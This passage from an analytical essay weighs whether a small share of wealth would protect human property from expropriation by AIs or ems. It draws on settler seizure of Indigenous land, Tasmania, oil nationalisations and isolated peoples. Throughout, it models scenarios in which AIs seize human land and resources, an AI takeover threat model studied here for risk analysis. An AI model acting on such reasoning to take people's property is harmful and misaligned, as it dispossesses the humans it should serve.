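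Hanson answered that he had offered a reasonable hope and few guarantees. Caplan replied on Econlib that guarantees were irrelevant. He said his argument implied that humans would probably be wiped out about a year into the em era, and he asked Hanson what was wrong with it. Caplan's figure actually implies a 39% chance in the first year, so "probably" would apply only from the second. Even so, Hanson's modesty about what follows the em era isn't a reply to Caplan's calculation, which covers the era's first hundred generations.

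The weak point in Caplan's calculation is the assumption that the risk is independent across generations. The 0.5% may partly reflect our ignorance about what ems would be like, rather than a separate risk in each generation. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their institutions are sound and never lead to expropriation, and a 10% chance that they are fragile, with a 5% risk of expropriation per generation. The first generation's risk is 0.5%, as Caplan assumes, but the risk over 100 generations is just under 10%, because most of the uncertainty is about which kind of institutions ems would have.

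| How the risk behaves | First generation | Within 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, always 0.5% | 0.5% | 39% |
| 90% chance of sound institutions, 10% chance of fragile ones | 0.5% | 10% |
| Halves every ten generations as habits settle | 0.5% | 7% |
| Doubles every ten generations as humans weaken | 0.5% | Over 99% |

Caplan himself doesn't expect the expropriation to happen. He thinks people would select ems so heavily for docility that the ems would pose no serious threat. If he is right, the 0.5% figure is far too high for every generation.

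The length of a generation may also be the wrong measure. Ems could debate a seizure for a thousand of their own years in a few human months, but they could build weapons and occupy land only as fast as the physical work allowed. If they can mount only one serious attempt in a human year, a hundred generations of debate in that year would still lead to only one attempt. Passing laws and issuing new shares don't require factories, though, so fast minds could try those far more often.

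## What human history shows about small and weak holdings

If a small share protects property, weak owners should become safer as their stronger neighbours outgrow them. In the United States, the settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, while Indigenous nations held less and less of the continent. Over the same period, settlers and their government went from mostly buying land to often fighting for it.

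### Buying land and fighting for it

According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties between settlers and Indigenous nations far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years. The economists Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, try to explain this shift with a model in which each side weighs the likely result and cost of a fight against the terms they could agree on.

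Indigenous holdings were a smaller part of the American economy in the later period, so a falling share can't have made them safer from attack. Anderson and McChesney argue that attacks increased because the people who wanted the land bore less of the burden of fighting for it. Early settlers had to fight for themselves or call on a local militia. After the Mexican War of the 1840s, a standing army fought for them, and taxpayers across the country paid for it. The Mises Institute reports that, by their estimates, this army added almost 12 battles a year and its growth before and during the Civil War added around 25, after allowing for population change and newly settled land. Railways and better guns arrived in the same decades, and some nomadic peoples in the West had no leader who could make a binding treaty. Some of the increase attributed to the army may therefore be due to these factors,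 but they also made fighting easier or bargaining harder.

The legal scholar Eric Kades argues in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* that settlers took land by whatever method brought them the smallest losses in lives and money, and would have been more brutal if brutality had reduced those losses. At first, violence brought them heavy losses. King Philip's War, in the 1670s, killed one in twelve of Plymouth Colony's adult men and damaged or destroyed over half its towns. In 1783 George Washington advised Congress to buy Indigenous land because buying would cost less than war.

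But a sale under threat can be partly a seizure. Kades illustrates this with a bargaining game in which peace is worth 10 units to the two sides together, and war destroys 80% of that. The first number in each cell is the United States' payoff, and the second is the Indigenous nation's.

| | Nation bargains hard | Nation gives way |
|---|---|---|
| United States bargains hard | War: 2 and 0 | 9 and 1 |
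| United States gives way | 3 and 7 | 5 and 5 |

With these numbers, the United States would rather give way than go to war, so a nation that is sure to bargain hard can get 7 for its land. If a cheaper army raises the American payoff from war from 2 to 4, the United States does better by bargaining hard whatever the nation does, and the nation has to settle for 1. The cheaper army therefore lowers the price of the land from 7 to 1 without a war.

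There is some evidence that the government used its military strength to pay less for Indigenous land. Wood (1992) concluded this from the terms of treaties in *The elasticity of force*. *Violence, coercion, and settler colonialism* (2021) criticises earlier models for allowing only free exchange or total war, and instead models settlers who use violence to lower the price of land before buying it. A count of treaties therefore overstates how much land Indigenous nations sold freely.

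The law also lowered the price of Indigenous land. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court held that only the government could acquire land from Indigenous nations. Kades argues that this stopped settlers from bidding against one another. AIs that wanted human land could likewise avoid competing bids by agreeing on a single buyer, and the owners would then get less than the land was worth even if they were free to refuse.

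Kades argues that disease and the loss of wild game mattered much more than war. Settlers displaced Indigenous people from their hunting grounds by killing or driving away the game. If a territory was worth 100 to its owners with game and 10 without, they might refuse an offer of 50 one year and accept 15 a few years later. The settlers lost little when the game disappeared because they wanted the land for farming.

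### How much the land was worth

Comparing places helps separate the effect of a holding's absolute value from the effect of its share of total wealth. Carlos, Feir and Redish, in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (2022), compare Michigan with Georgia. In the 1830s the government wanted Indigenous people in both to move west. Only 651 of the roughly 8,000 in Michigan went, and by 1850 about 6,000 were living in the state on reservations or on land they had bought. The Cherokee in Georgia had productive farms, and prospectors found gold on part of their territory, but the army forced them out. Both groups held a tiny share of the nation's wealth, but settlers wanted the Georgia land more, which Carlos and colleagues think is probably why the Michigan communities fared better.

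In 1851, more than a hundred Native nations in California signed treaties that would have left them about 8.5 million acres, or 11% of the land involved. The US Senate rejected the treaties, and the nations lost the land without compensation. Senator John Weller of California explained that the reserved land contained minerals, and that once digging there became profitable, miners would move in and the whole army couldn't expel them.

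Weller's remark also shows that the wealth that mattered was the individual settler's. One more farm or mine was trivial to the United States, but occupying even a small plot could have doubled what a poor family owned. In 1820 the smallest plot of public land on sale, 80 acres, cost $100, or about a hundred days' wages for a farm worker in Massachusetts. A poor family's stake ratio was therefore high even though the Indigenous share of the economy was low. Congress had allowed the army to remove squatters in 1807, but the army rarely did. As squatters gained votes, Congress gave them the first right to buy the land they occupied. Carlos and colleagues also find that even sparse settlement in a neighbouring county made a nation more likely to lose its land within the decade.

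The total loss of Indigenous land was enormous. *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) compared historical records for the contiguous United States with present-day tribal boundaries.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Area with a documented tribal presence, historically | 7.0 million km² |
| Area with a recognised tribal presence today | 0.43 million km² (94% less) |
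| Tribes with no recognised land today | 42% |
| Average size of the remaining tribes' land, relative to their historical land | 2.6% |
| Chance that tribal land lies over oil and gas, relative to historical land | 19% lower |
| Rainfall on tribal land, relative to historical land | 23% lower |

The historical area is approximate because the researchers counted the whole of any county where a tribe was present. Even a large error would not explain most of the loss.

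The remaining land is hotter and drier and has less oil and gas, as one would expect if settlers took the best land first. But it is also lower and flatter, which may make it easier to farm. The 19% difference in the chance of oil is small compared with the 94% loss of land, so low value seems to have protected owners only weakly once settlers arrived in large numbers.

Indigenous peoples kept losing land even after their share became small. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, the government divided reservations into individual plots. By the usual estimate, tribes lost 90 million acres (about 364,000 square kilometres) as a result. That is only 5% of the historical area, but it is equivalent to 85% of the land that Farrell and colleagues record for all tribes today.

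Officials chose land in Oklahoma for some tribes without knowing that it lay over large oil fields. The Osage became rich from their oil in the 1920s. Some of their white neighbours and legal guardians then cheated them, and others murdered some of them to inherit their oil income. The tribe's share of American wealth was tiny throughout, but its members were in much more danger once their land was valuable.

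### Cherokee removal and Tasmania

Assadi doubts that expropriation on this scale was rational, even for people who cared nothing for the victims. Thomas Jefferson had expected the Cherokee to take up modern farming, which would let them live on less land and give up the rest. Assadi thinks this policy was working until Andrew Jackson abandoned it, a change Assadi blames on racist ideology and the government's inability to keep settlers out. He argues that the removal made other tribes less willing to trust American offers and so prolonged costly wars.

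He may be right about the country as a whole. But like the small AI firm in the earlier example, the settlers who wanted the land left most of the cost to others.

Removal also fits poorly with Assadi's argument about Alaska, in which a seizure frightens other property owners. Carlos and colleagues argue that settlers' property rights grew stronger in the same century that Indigenous rights grew weaker. They quote Alexis de Tocqueville, who wrote in 1840 that love of property was keener in the United States than anywhere else. White landowners evidently didn't conclude that their farms would be next. The American economy might have grown faster if the government had kept its treaties, but it suffered nothing like the collapse that Assadi describes under War Communism.

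Assadi would probably reply that the two sides did not share a legal system. He thinks rational expropriation mostly happens between groups that meet as strangers, and he expects AIs to develop within human law. The Cherokee were not quite strangers, though. They had treaties with the United States, and they took Georgia to the Supreme Court. In 1832 the Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the ruling did not prevent their removal. They lacked political power, since they were not citizens and had no votes in Congress.

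He also points out that conquerors often left people some property. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948, and neither the Mongols nor the conquistadors took everything. But those conquerors wanted taxes and labour from the people they ruled. An AI that can do the work itself has less reason to leave humans any property.

Tasmania is Assadi's most plausible example of a rational total seizure. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its people had only simple tools when the British arrived around 1800. In his account, the Tasmanians had no authorities with whom the colonists could negotiate. The colonists killed many of them in a short war and sent the survivors to a penal colony, where they gradually died out. He concludes that humans would be in most danger if they suddenly met a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs.

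The British lived in Tasmania for about twenty years before the worst fighting, which came when sheep farmers spread over the grasslands in the 1820s. The colonists did not seize everything at once, and they took far more when they had a profitable use for the land. Force was also expensive. In 1830, over 2,000 soldiers, settlers and convicts swept the settled districts for weeks and captured only two people. The colonial government had more success when George Augustus Robinson travelled among the remaining Aboriginal groups and persuaded most of them to leave, partly with promises that the colony did not keep. So the colony was able to negotiate, and it did so to make the seizure cheaper.

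Tasmania was well under 1% of the British Empire's land, but the empire's size did not protect the island's Aboriginal people. The decision to take their land depended much more on settler farmers in Tasmania, for whom a few thousand acres of pasture was a fortune, than on the empire as a whole.

### Oil companies and their hosts

Oil fields are useful for testing these ideas because their value changes quickly while the oil stays in the same place. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) studied nationalisations around the world from 1960 to 2006 and found that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. This held even when they compared each country only with itself at other times. In a VoxEU summary of an earlier version, they counted 73 cases between 1960 and 2002. Most happened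 in the 1970s, when prices were at record levels, and there were almost none in the 1980s and 1990s.

Governments sometimes seize oil fields even though they could raise taxes instead and leave the more efficient company in charge. The government also enforces its own contract with the company, so only the loss of later revenue deters it from breaking that contract. An invented example shows how a price rise can make seizure more profitable than taxation. A field earns 100 a year, and the company pays 60 of that in tax. If the government seizes the field, it gets the full 100 this year but only 50 a year after that, because it runs the field less well. All the later years together count five times as much as this year.

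| Oil price | Gain this year | Later loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40 | 50 | Tax |
| Doubles for one year | 80 | 50 | Seize |
| Doubles for good | 80 | 100 | Tax |

A higher value doesn't always make seizure more attractive. A permanent rise increases both the government's gain from seizure and its later loss, so the decision stays the same, as in Thompson's model of taxation. A temporary rise makes the immediate gain large compared with what the government gives up later. If the government could run the field as well as the company does, it would lose nothing later and would seize the field whether the price was high or low.

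High oil prices raise both a field's absolute value and its share of the national economy, so we can't tell from these results alone which matters. Stroebel and van Benthem (2013) come closer to separating the two in *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, which examines 2,468 contracts in 38 countries. Many contracts protect the government against low prices in return for letting the company keep more when prices are high. High prices also tempt the government to seize the field, so we would expect companies to offer this protection only to governments they trust not to.

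In Stroebel and van Benthem's model, a country that is richer and less dependent on oil gains less from seizing a field, but it also has less to fear if foreign companies cut it off afterwards. In the data, the first effect was stronger. This is the best historical support in this section for the small-share argument, since it suggests that governments are less tempted to seize oil when they have plenty of other income. But the finding concerns the terms of contracts, and a country that relies on oil for a tenth of its income is still far from an AI economy in which humans own less than a thousandth of all wealth. They also find that countries seize oil more often when they are good at producing it themselves, and AIs that already ran the oil fields would be very good at producing it.

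### Owners with little worth taking

People have sometimes protected themselves by keeping little that others could steal. Peter Leeson's 2007 article *Trading with Bandits* describes west central Africa before colonial rule, where armed middlemen from the coast travelled inland to trade with villages or plunder them. The villagers usually couldn't outrun them, and refusing to trade with them the next time didn't protect against those who came to rob. So the villagers kept only small stocks of goods such as ivory, wax and rubber, and gathered more once a middleman had paid in advance. Thompson borrows this arrangement for his model of AIs.

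Nearly empty stores are as safe from a rich middleman as from a poor one, and so are holdings worth less than a court case costs. Leeson's evidence comes largely from travellers' accounts, so it shows that villagers used the strategy of keeping little in store but not how often it worked. The strategy also did not protect the villagers themselves, whom slave traders wanted too.

The kind of wealth people hold can matter more than the amount. *The Origin of the State* (Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali, 2022) tests this idea. It argues that rulers needed crops they could easily take, whereas the usual theory is that farming produced a surplus, which allowed rulers to live off taxes. Farmers harvest grain all at once and have to store it, so a tax collector knows when to come and where to look. Cassava can stay in the ground for many months, but it rots within days of being dug up.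 Grain also contains about twice as much energy per kilogram as fresh cassava, so it is easier to carry away.

The researchers combined records of hundreds of traditional societies with data on which crops grow best in each place. They found that societies developed more levels of political authority where grain had a larger advantage over roots and tubers, but they found no similar effect of land productivity. They also used the spread of American crops such as maize and potatoes to the rest of the world, because it changed what farmers could grow for reasons unrelated to local politics.

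This is evidence against a crude version of the absolute-value reply, in which richer land always attracts takers. The incentive to take depends on how much the taker gains beyond what they spend on collection. But the study measured political hierarchy, which is only indirect evidence about seizure, and states that tax grain may also protect farmers from bandits. Growing cassava, which can be hidden underground, would also be a poor defence against AIs, because they would want the field and its sunlight.

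In his 2002 article *The Rhino's Horn*, the economist Douglas Allen explains why owners might deliberately make their property less valuable. Poachers kill rhinos for their horns, so some game managers cut the horns off. Suppose a rhino is worth 100 to its owner with a horn and 70 without one. If poachers kill 60% of horned rhinos and 20% of dehorned ones, the owner can expect to keep only 40 by leaving the horn on, but 56 by removing it.

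Dehorning rhinos has a mixed record. In Zimbabwe in the early 1990s, poachers killed many dehorned rhinos anyway, since a stump remains and the horn grows back. But Timothy Kuiper and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that dehorning in reserves around South Africa's Kruger National Park reduced poaching by 78%. Poachers risk being caught or shot, and a much smaller horn is often not worth that risk. If they could kill rhinos from home without risk, the stump might be enough to motivate them.

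Humans could try something similar by selling whatever AIs want most and keeping the rest. A town might sell the ore deep below it and keep the surface. This works best when the owners can live without the valuable part, as a rhino can live without its horn. People can't give up sunlight, water or a tolerable climate, and an expanding agent may also want the ground under the town.

### Isolated peoples

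Erdil's example of North Sentinel Island seems to support the small-share argument. India could easily take the island, which covers about 60 square kilometres in the Bay of Bengal, but instead bans visitors. The islanders own a negligible share of India's wealth, but they also have nothing that India is known to need, and they shoot arrows at people who land.

A few hundred Shompen, most of whom avoid outsiders, live on Great Nicobar, another Indian island a few hundred kilometres to the south. Their share of Indian wealth is also negligible, but the island lies near one of the world's busiest shipping routes, and the Indian government has approved a large port, an airport and a new town there. The government says it will not displace the Shompen, while critics expect the project to destroy much of the forest they depend on. Two islands can't prove much, but a small share of wealth did not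 keep developers away from Great Nicobar.

Survival International, which campaigns for the rights of Indigenous peoples, counted 196 isolated groups in ten countries in an October 2025 report. It found that nearly 65% of them faced threats from logging, about 40% from mining and around 20% from farming businesses, and warned that half could disappear within ten years. A campaigning organisation may lean towards alarming forecasts, but the figures on threats suggest that loggers and miners go where there is timber or ore, however poor the people living there are.

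Most people whom stronger neighbours left alone had holdings that were both small relative to the neighbours' wealth and worth little in absolute terms, so either fact could explain their survival. Cases in which only one of these was true are more useful to compare.

| | Small beside the taker's wealth | Large beside the taker's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Worth little after the cost of taking | North Sentinel: left alone | Village with nearly empty stores, facing a poor middleman: often left alone |
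| Worth a lot after the cost of taking | Cherokee farms and gold: taken | Oil fields in an oil-dependent country: sometimes taken when prices are high |

The outcomes follow the table's rows much more closely than its columns. This is only a rough pattern in a few well-known cases, and the contracts that Stroebel and van Benthem studied suggest that share also has some effect. But it is hard to find people who kept something valuable and easy to take just because the taker was already rich.

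### How AIs might differ from human takers

Weak peoples often benefited from rivalry among the strong. As Kades recounts, the nations around the Great Lakes dealt with the French, then the British and then the Americans. For a long time neither these nations nor the newcomers could get what they wanted by force, so they had to accommodate each other. This ended as American power grew. Rival AIs might also restrain one another, but they would seek humans' favor only if humans could still affect which AI prevailed or supply something useful. French traders depended on Indigenous trappers for furs, but AIs may not depend on people for anything.

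Some people on the stronger side also sympathized with the weaker side. India bans visits to North Sentinel partly to protect the islanders from disease. Many Americans opposed Cherokee removal, and the removal bill passed the House of Representatives by only a few votes. We can't tell how many peoples would have kept their land without that sympathy, so history may make indifferent AIs look safer than they would be. AIs with more sympathy than nineteenth-century settlers would be safer than we would expect from history.

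The limited reach of stronger groups also protected weaker ones. Armies had to feed soldiers and horses far from home, and settlers could farm only where there was enough rain. Much of the land that Indigenous nations kept was land that nobody else could use yet. Some of that land could be among the first that AIs want, because many American reservations lie in hot, dry places that are poor for growing wheat but excellent for solar power.

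Much of the pressure on Indigenous land came from thousands of poor families, each of whom could gain a great deal from one farm while the government paid for the wars. A few large AIs that kept firm control of their agents would bear more of the cost of any conflict they started, so they would have less reason to seize human property. An economy of many small AI firms would be more like the American frontier, and human property would be less safe there.
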